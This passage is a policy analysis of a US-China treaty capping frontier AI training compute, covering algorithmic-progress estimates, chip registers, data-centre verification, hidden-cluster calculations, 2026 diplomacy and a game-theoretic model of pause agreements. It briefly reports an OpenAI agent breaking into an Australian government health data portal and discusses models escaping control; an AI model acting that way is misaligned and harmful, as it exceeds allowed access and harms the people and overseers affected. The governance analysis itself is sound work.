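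The rate is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about 9 a year among the most efficient models (range 3 to 40). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025, by tracking the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of capability. Epoch AI warns that this method fits trends to only a handful of data points and has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a factor of 30,000 a year.

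A low cap might also loosen more slowly than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested older and newer ways of building language models at small scale. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, all the improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8. When the results are extrapolated to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models alone cuts it by a factor of 352. If better methods help mostly at large scale, developers who cannot scale up will gain less from them. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's results imply a gain of only 2.23 times a year at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. But this is a very long extrapolation, because the largest experiments used about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

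A cap would also not limit what small models can learn from large ones that already exist. In an early example of this technique, called distillation, a small language model kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training compute. So planning for the slow rate seems unwise, and a treaty with a fixed cap should at least require a review every few months.

The MIRI draft would restrict research to keep its limits from loosening. It would stop or supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, lets developers train across scattered sites to avoid inspectors, or produces better AI chips. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and his colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that without these restrictions, progress would threaten the agreement even if it came in sudden jumps like the transformer,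 which by one estimate cut training compute about sevenfold on its own.

Their case is sound if the cap has to last for decades, but the ban would have to cover training data as well as algorithms. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress to better data, and Surge AI, which supplies such data, already earns more than $1 billion a year. The draft counts selecting and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models, so officials would have to judge which improvements to a dataset were large enough to ban.

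### A cap with no exchange rate

Nobody has shown which compute cap corresponds to a given probability of extinction. A government that wanted to limit the risk to one in a million a year would not know how many FLOP to allow. To work that out, it would need to know what a model of each size could do, how likely that model was to escape control, and what would follow. Assessors' estimates of the last two differ by a factor of a hundred. The MIRI draft describes its thresholds as guesses.

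Its reply is that a cautious cap needs no exact conversion. If nobody knows where the danger begins, and crossing that point could be fatal, the parties can choose a level that is low on any reasonable view. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is below the roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and that has not escaped anyone's control. One more model of that size, made with the same methods, would add very little risk whether the true chance of catastrophe from superintelligence is 1% or 90%.

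This is a good reply, and it explains how states could agree on a cap while disagreeing about the odds. It does not work for the band of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, because people have far less experience with models that large. It also depends on the methods staying the same, so it holds only as long as the research restrictions do.

A cautious cap also blocks every safe and useful model between the cap and the unknown point where models become dangerous. A government that puts the risk at 10% may accept that loss, while one that puts it at 0.01% will ask for a cap a thousand times higher. Neither can prove that the other's margin is wrong, because there is no known way to convert a probability of extinction into a cap. They would have the same dispute about when to lift the cap. The MIRI draft suggests waiting for a years-long record of success in solving alignment problems,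 which is also a matter of judgement.

Existing models also limit what a cap can do. Scher and his colleagues write that if a model could already do great harm, or substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Models may be close to meeting that condition. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. It sees this as a sign that AI is helping them.

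Tests of models trained below a cap would be the first place to look for signs that it was losing its effect. Partly for this reason, the MIRI draft provides for evaluations of models trained between its two thresholds. The parties could also agree in advance on a reference score, taken from a model at the cap on the day the treaty began. Whenever a model trained with a tenth of the compute matched that score, the cap would fall to a tenth of its level unless both powers voted to keep it. Other warning signs would be many training runs just under the threshold, or sudden growth in the work that companies classified as safety research or customer service.

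## Checking that states and companies comply

A cap on training compute restrains only those who comply, so the United States and China would each want evidence that the other was not secretly exceeding it. To provide that evidence, inspectors would have to find out where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide compliance checking into three tasks: bringing new chips under monitoring, finding existing chips that their owners have not declared, and making sure that monitored chips aren't used to break the rules. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the effort goes into watching monitored chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because a violation that needs less compute can be hidden in a smaller building.

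In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six "layers" of verification, based on the kinds of evidence that inspectors could collect. Each layer could in principle work without the others, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The scheme covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness | State in late 2026 |
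|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Each side must trust chips that the other may have altered | Basic versions on sale, unproven against states |
| Taps on network cables | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | The fastest links are hard to tap | Pilot |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for a site's activity | Needs a separate trusted cluster to re-run samples | Early tests |
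| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent stories | Some people lie well | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects | Other countries cannot check the evidence | In use for other weapons |

Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around the three technical layers until engineers have solved a long list of problems.

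### Counting chips and tracing their supply

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that these chips need, three companies make their high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from these few plants to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They are not worried about secret factories in the next few years, because plants that can make frontier chips are too large and complex to hide.

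Chips already in use are harder to track because nobody has kept a central register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, of which Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips, about 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

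A treaty would therefore have to start with declarations. Each state would list its data centres and chips, and inspectors would visit and count a sample. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate a chip register as highly feasible in under a year. They assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks, and admit that this is very optimistic.

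Inspectors would then have to check that chips stay where their owners say they are. American officials already face this problem because smugglers divert chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate visits to data centres as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. Visits can also be staged. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that inspectors were shown dummy servers with copied serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines actually work. Live video costs less than a visit, but AI can now fake a video feed.

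A less intrusive method, which export officials don't yet use, is to have owners send in randomly chosen chips. The inspectorate would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby embassy. If the owner of 100,000 registered chips had diverted 1,000, a demand for 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, since 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.95. The burden would be modest, because an owner of that size would replace about 450 chips a year anyway at the failure rate in one study of Nvidia chips.

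Location checks are even less intrusive. A chip sends a signed reply to a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

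A location check cannot find a chip in a warehouse, and a capable adversary could distort the timing or steal the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies. Avellar and Grunewald think the method could be in use within about a year. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years, largely because they want it to withstand a well-funded state.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Chips that never entered the register would escape all these checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq, where, according to Avellar and Grunewald, its reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

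Outsiders can already find many of the largest AI data centres without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers look for sites in company announcements, news reports, social media posts and satellite images, then estimate each site's computing capacity from further images and building permits. The sites they have found hold about 15% of frontier chips, though they have looked only for large sites.

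Cooling equipment is the best sign of a data centre. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers that would be unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for classifying satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one.

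Electricity records offer limited help. A power company can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but by one estimate 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw at least that much, and so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. That conclusion rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. If a state is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise inspectors to focus on tracking chips and to treat the search for buildings as a supplement. They also expect that developers will be able to train one model across several sites, none of which would have to be large.

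### How large a hidden training run could be

Suppose an H100 averages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second during training, about 40% of its peak speed. The time a hidden cluster needs is the size of the run divided by the product of the number of chips and this rate. The table covers the range of caps in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| Hidden H100s | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
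|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

If China hid 5% of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to it, it would have 56,000 hidden chips. They could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 12 hours and one of 10<sup>26</sup> in 52 days, but would need 17 months for 10<sup>27</sup>. They would draw about 56 megawatts, which satellites would probably detect at a single site but might miss if the chips were spread over several. A country with ten times as many chips could hide ten times as many by hiding the same 5%. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to want American chips counted more precisely than their own.

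The strictest caps are the hardest to verify. A thousand chips in an ordinary building could break the MIRI draft's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month. Breaking a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide. Hidden chips could also do more over time as training became more efficient. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the central figure in Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50, a thousand hidden chips could after one year do in 29 days what would have taken 9.5 months. At the older estimate of threefold a year, the same speedup would take about two years.

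A secret project also needs capable staff, an existing model to build on, or both. The table gives only the computing time, so a real project would take longer.

### Confirming what declared data centres are doing

The surest way to stop declared chips from training a model is to switch them off and check that they stay off, which inspectors could do today. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the reliable last resort. But governments and companies will want to keep using most of their chips, so inspectors need a way to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

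Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that inspectors could add to existing data centres. It relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The system would work as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables record a hash of everything that passes through, with the time. The company keeps the data itself.
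2. The company declares what its chips were doing.
3. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the company must produce the matching data inside a sealed computing area on the site.
4. Computers there re-run that piece of work and compare the results with the record.
5. Only an agreed answer, such as whether the work matched the declaration, leaves the facility.

Random checks suit this problem because a state that wants to cheat secretly fails if inspectors catch it even once. Cankaya would like the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, he estimates that devices at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the site's cost, and devices on optical links inside it between 0.2% and 1.5%. Tapping the copper cables within server racks would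 cost more and take at least a year to prepare. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a similar method for recording all traffic in and out of a cluster.

Prototypes exist for parts of this. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a pilot that reruns work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including failures. Other researchers are trying to identify a chip's work from the electricity it uses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured only one model of chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could expose a state trying to disguise its work.

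Security features inside chips could eventually give inspectors the most complete view. Some chips already hold a secret key and can run programs that their owners cannot alter, but nobody has shown that these features would withstand a state with physical access to the chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a tamper-proof unit attached to each chip, with a processor that checks whether the chip is following the rules, would take two to five years. Their estimate assumed a determined government effort, which has not begun.

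### Showing that chips only serve users

One important case is inference verification, which means showing that chips said to be answering users' requests are not also training a model. Training usually requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, because each chip has to share its updates to the model with the others. Chips that answer users exchange far less data and send out mostly text.

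Inspectors could slow the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. At 100 kilobytes a second, which is probably enough for today's text services, a 3-gigabyte piece of a model would take more than eight hours to transfer.

Slow links alone would probably delay training very little, however. Developers have found ways to train with much less communication. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, also consists largely of running the model, so it resembles ordinary service. Analysts have therefore set a higher bar. With current training methods, they think any one of three measures would probably be enough:

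- Inspectors account for more than 95% of a site's computing or memory with declared work. Cheating with the remaining 5% would add little to what a state might already have in hidden sites.
- Inspectors erase the chips' memory every few minutes, which leaves too little time to load a forbidden model over a slow link.
- When inspectors re-run samples of the output, they find that less than 0.01% of it could be something else. Early prototypes left about 1% unexplained, a hundred times too much, partly because the same model doesn't always give exactly the same answer twice.

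Memory checks must be very precise to work. A hundred chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each have 19,200 gigabytes in total, so someone could hide a 1-gigabyte model in 0.005% of it. One proposed test is to fill the spare memory with random data and request parts of it without warning, since a chip that had stored something else there could not return the requested parts in time.

No published prototype is known to have met any of these standards. Even a prototype that met them might provide only about a year before developers found training methods that worked within the limits. If AI were already doing most of the research, those methods might come sooner.

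### Checking models and research

Inspectors can use hashes to confirm that the model a company deploys is the one they tested. The tests are less dependable. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification survey says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. An unexpectedly good score could still prompt an investigation, but a state would not submit a secret model for testing.

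Rules about research are harder to verify than rules about training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods that might help, from reviews of training code to sting operations. He cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the improvements behind them took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable.

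Inspectors could still make forbidden discoveries harder to use. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and researchers need far more chips to find out which ones. If the largest clusters were monitored, inspectors could examine the code for each training run there and reject new methods. AI could do much of the reading and pass only suspicious passages to inspectors. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at all of the country's nuclear power plants since 1978, and an AI inspectorate could station them at the leading AI companies.

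A ban might also deter people. Scher informally guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level if such research became a crime. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that the authorities would catch them. It also assumes that humans do the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a hidden data centre might need only a few human researchers. Scher also warns that governments could use close surveillance of scientists for political repression.

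### Protecting people who report violations

Employees may know about a secret project that no satellite could find. If each person on such a project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92% with 500 people and 10% with 20. A government could make a report less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, or by using AI in place of people.

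Whistleblowers therefore need protection outside the state that is cheating. Scher recommends secure and anonymous ways to report, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international inspectorate would need a way to fund rewards that didn't depend on fining the state it accused. Rewards would also attract false claims, so each report would need further checking.

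Interviews and surprise inspections could help check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. An AI agreement could include the same rule, but it would need governments willing to use it.

### Whether inspections would expose secrets

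Inspectors with enough access to catch cheating may also see secrets worth stealing. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have helped distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also have been used for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

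AI makes the problem worse because a spy who copies a model has the whole product, and because the chips that serve customers may also do military work. Uppsala University makes a similar comparison with chemical weapons, saying that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can do many kinds of work.

The monitoring equipment could be a threat. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification Tech* (2026) links China's distrust of Western verification technology to a 2025 dispute in which Nvidia was rebuked after US lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Beijing is therefore unlikely to accept a system that relies on features inside American chips.

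Cankaya's system is partly a reply to these objections. The company's data never leaves the site, and inspectors receive only hashes and the agreed answer. Each side supplies processors it trusts to re-run the samples, so each set of results checks the other. The company can also copy everything the inspectors' devices send out. Baker and colleagues instead propose a small, neutral cluster that both sides could physically secure. Scher and Thiergart say such shared infrastructure would be hard to achieve. Inspectors can also do more of their work remotely. Uppsala University found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

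These replies are convincing for commercial data centres, where the owners mainly want to protect models and customer data. They are weaker for military sites, whose location or size may be secret. They also do not solve the problem of evidence from spies, since a government that accused a rival might have to reveal how it got the evidence.

Hardware faults could also cause false alarms. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it screened five million and faults made one in a million fail, inspectors would have five false alarms a day to explain. A cheat could dismiss a real alarm as another fault, and a suspicious government might treat a fault as cheating. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm, and test the equipment long enough to know how often it fails.

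### Which rules states could verify, and when

| Rule | When states could verify it | What might still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Every new AI chip goes to a registered site | Within about a year, with access to the main factories | Chips lost or stolen on the way |
| Declared chips stay switched off | Now, with inspectors on site | Very little |
| No undeclared site holds 100,000 H100s | Now, with fairly high confidence | The best-hidden site of a determined state |
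| Declared chips only serve users | Perhaps one to three years | Training disguised as ordinary service |
| Nobody trains above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Within a few years | A slow run spread over hidden sites |
| Nobody trains above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | At declared sites within a few years, at hidden ones not reliably | A month's work on 1,000 hidden chips |
| Companies deploy only models that have passed set tests | Within a few years, at declared sites | Dangerous abilities that the tests miss |
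| Nobody researches better algorithms | Not with any known method | Most small experiments |

These dates depend as much on access and money as on engineering. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rules about data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. According to Free Times, the US government says the tools aren't yet mature enough to support a treaty. That is true of the technical layers, but it is no reason to delay a chip register, which needs no new technology and becomes harder to complete with every chip that goes unrecorded.

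A ban on algorithmic research should not be a condition for an agreement, because governments could not tell whether others were complying. They could still adopt a ban as a deterrent if they assumed some research would continue and lowered the compute cap to compensate.

If verification were failing, factories would probably report more chips than the register contained, or a country's models would improve faster than its declared computing allowed. Inspectors might also meet more delays and refusals, and more alarms that the host blamed on faulty equipment.

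The United States and China could test methods of checking compliance before they agreed on any limit. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to settle a dispute about how well their instruments worked. Each government could similarly let the other monitor one small computing cluster for a few months while the host's engineers tried to run forbidden work on it undetected.

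## Getting the United States and China to join and stay

Nearly every frontier AI developer is subject to the government of the United States or China, so an agreement without either of them would limit very little. By December 2026 the two countries had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, warn each other of serious incidents, and keep people in charge of major military decisions, but neither had agreed to slow AI development.

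### From Lima to Shenzhen

The earliest promise came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human, not an AI system, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Officials of the two countries had held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024, but they did not hold another in the next two years. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

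Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's official list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), places AI seventh of eight. The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using "AI". Since US documents now use "super intelligence" for all AI, a treaty to ban superintelligence in the older sense would need to define the term.

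The incident channel is the most practical of these results but also the least finished. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he had not said whether it was working. No one had publicly defined an incident either. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call.

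Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up such a channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on, and probably employ technical staff to do it. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. An OpenAI agent has already got into an Australian government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was under attack.

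Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. That would leave out most military decisions. Even the broader version might be met by an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds. Neither version applies to a company that loses control of a model it is testing.

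### What each government has refused

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He sounded more open on the way home. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that he told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Any serious limit on frontier training would probably destroy that much value.

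Bessent has been clearer. He told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with the AI race. "We must stay ahead" in that race, he said, and the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep working at the frontier. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

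Chinese officials have said less about speed. Xi spoke at the White House of ensuring that AI "is always under human control", and in May a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance together. The September list doesn't include a slowdown. These statements don't confirm Trump's claim that China wants to leave AI alone, but they contain no offer of restraint either. According to press reports gathered in *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, Washington wanted the September talks to bring help against AI-directed cyberattacks and an end to the copying of American models, while Beijing wanted looser controls on chips.

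### Why each side would race

Governments can behave this way even if they believe the race is dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, illustrates why with a game between a leading and a following country. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives each country a payoff for every combination of choices. With the United States as leader and China as follower, the payoffs are:

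| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 2.5 each | US 0.6, China 3.2 |
| **United States advances** | US 3.2, China 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control of advanced AI at 4. If only one country advances, it gets full control. Otherwise they split control equally, which is worth 2 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.

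The United States and China would both prefer mutual restraint to a race. But if China pauses, the United States gets a higher payoff by advancing (3.2) than by pausing (2.5), and if China advances, the United States still does better by advancing (1.0 against 0.6). China faces the same choice, so without an enforceable agreement both race, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused.

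One country's caution may not help much in the meantime, and some forms of it could do harm. Gan simulated a race in which the chance of catastrophe is 80%. When only the leader adopted a monthly ceiling on risk, the kind of rule the AI Futures Project prefers, the chance rose to 97%. The ceiling slowed the leader just before the most dangerous stage, and the reckless follower caught up at that stage. Capping the leader's research at 5% of its compute and giving 25% to safety lowered the chance from 80% to 41%, because that rule spread the delay over the whole period.

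A joint pause did much better. If both countries stopped for 12 months and continued their safety research, the chance of catastrophe fell to 27%. A 24-month pause reduced it to 7%, and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either completes the transition to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If the other country's programme remained dangerous until it also completed the transition, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause would be 79%.

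### Plan A and the response window

The AI Futures Project has written Plan A, a scenario for such an agreement. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open.

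A five-year pause gives each side five years in which to cheat. Gan's model is a way to test whether an agreement of this kind could last, and it starts with the **catch-up time**, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stood still. The follower is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through "diffusion", meaning what it learns from the leader's work, and at first diffusion supplies about four-fifths of its progress. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. If both kinds of progress ran at steady rates, the catch-up time would be

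T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ at about 13% and u at 3.9, T is about 12 months, twice the original lead.

The estimate of a six-month American lead seems reasonable for now. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not closely follow American ones. The larger gap supports the idea that much of China's speed comes from having someone to follow.

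The **response window** is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If China secretly breaks the pause and the United States finds out within the window, the United States restarts and both countries return to the race, which is worth 1.0 to each. If the United States finds out too late, China gets 3.2.

Inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. If q is the chance that they find out in time, cheating is worth 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q) on average. That equals the 2.5 from complying when q is about 32%, and at any higher chance cheating is worth less than complying. If inspectors have 12 months to uncover a secret programme, a system that would take 31 months on average is good enough.

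A shorter window requires better monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, a system that would uncover a programme after 18 months on average costs each country 1.5, exactly what each gains from restraint, so neither would pay for a better one. That system can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country's AI advances, but in Gan's model their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that started in the second year would have far more computing power than one that started in the first, and would take less time to reach the American level. The time to respond to a breakout therefore falls, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI stays the same.

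| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Value of the agreement to each country after monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so at 24 months each country would rather race than pay for the monitoring it needs. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. An inspection rule that was adequate at the start can also become useless. If the rule gave inspectors a year to detect cheating and China cheated in month 12, inspectors who found out ten months later would have met the standard, but China would have caught up after 8.6 months.

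| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The United States needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| China has as much compute as the United States, but is still six months behind | Never |
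| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes mutual restraint safer and therefore more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and monitoring is easier to justify. The game stops applying from month 31.8 of the 36-month pause because the pause would then end before a country that cheated could catch up, not because cooperation breaks down.

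Even the best of these results falls well short of Plan A's five years. Plan A would also pause later, at the level of top human experts, whereas Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. In his model, the same chips produce research ten times as fast at the later stage, so a breakout from Plan A might move even faster. Anyone proposing such a plan would need to show how monitoring could become cheaper, or the chip stock grow more slowly, over those five years.

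### Which inputs are assumptions

The dates are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control. The monitoring cost, the branch risks and the 36-month pause are also assumptions. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The window for discovering an American breakout is also assumed to be 12 months. If that window shrank as chips accumulated, and a 12-month advance were decisive, cooperation could hold only until month 12.4.

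Gan also assumes that a country loses its position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. But in Gan's calibration, if China cheated from the first day and the United States waited out the full 36 months, the United States would restart and still be first to reach AI that outdoes human scientists. Being overtaken would matter only if China could use its temporary lead for something decisive, such as an attack. The window shrank in every variation Gan tried, so that finding is more secure than the dates.

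The model makes two assumptions that are too pessimistic for a well-designed treaty. First, it assumes that chips keep accumulating at full speed. If the treaty also limited how many new chips each country could install, the window would shrink more slowly or not at all. Second, it assumes that a cheating country can use its whole normal research programme. Inspectors who tracked nearly all chips could confine a secret project to perhaps a twentieth of the chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so a twentieth of the compute would mean 22% of the speed. By the formula above, China's catch-up time at the start of the pause would rise from 12 months to about 22. A thorough chip register could therefore do more for the agreement than a better estimate of each side's capabilities.

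The model gives a more optimistic picture of what deterrence achieves. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Spending the most on monitoring that either country would accept would cut this only to 51% at the start of the pause. To cut it to 5%, each country would have to spend about 6.7, more than four times what it gains from the agreement. A government that thought superintelligence could kill everyone would want to prevent a breakout, and knowing that the gamble would be unprofitable for its rival might not reassure it.

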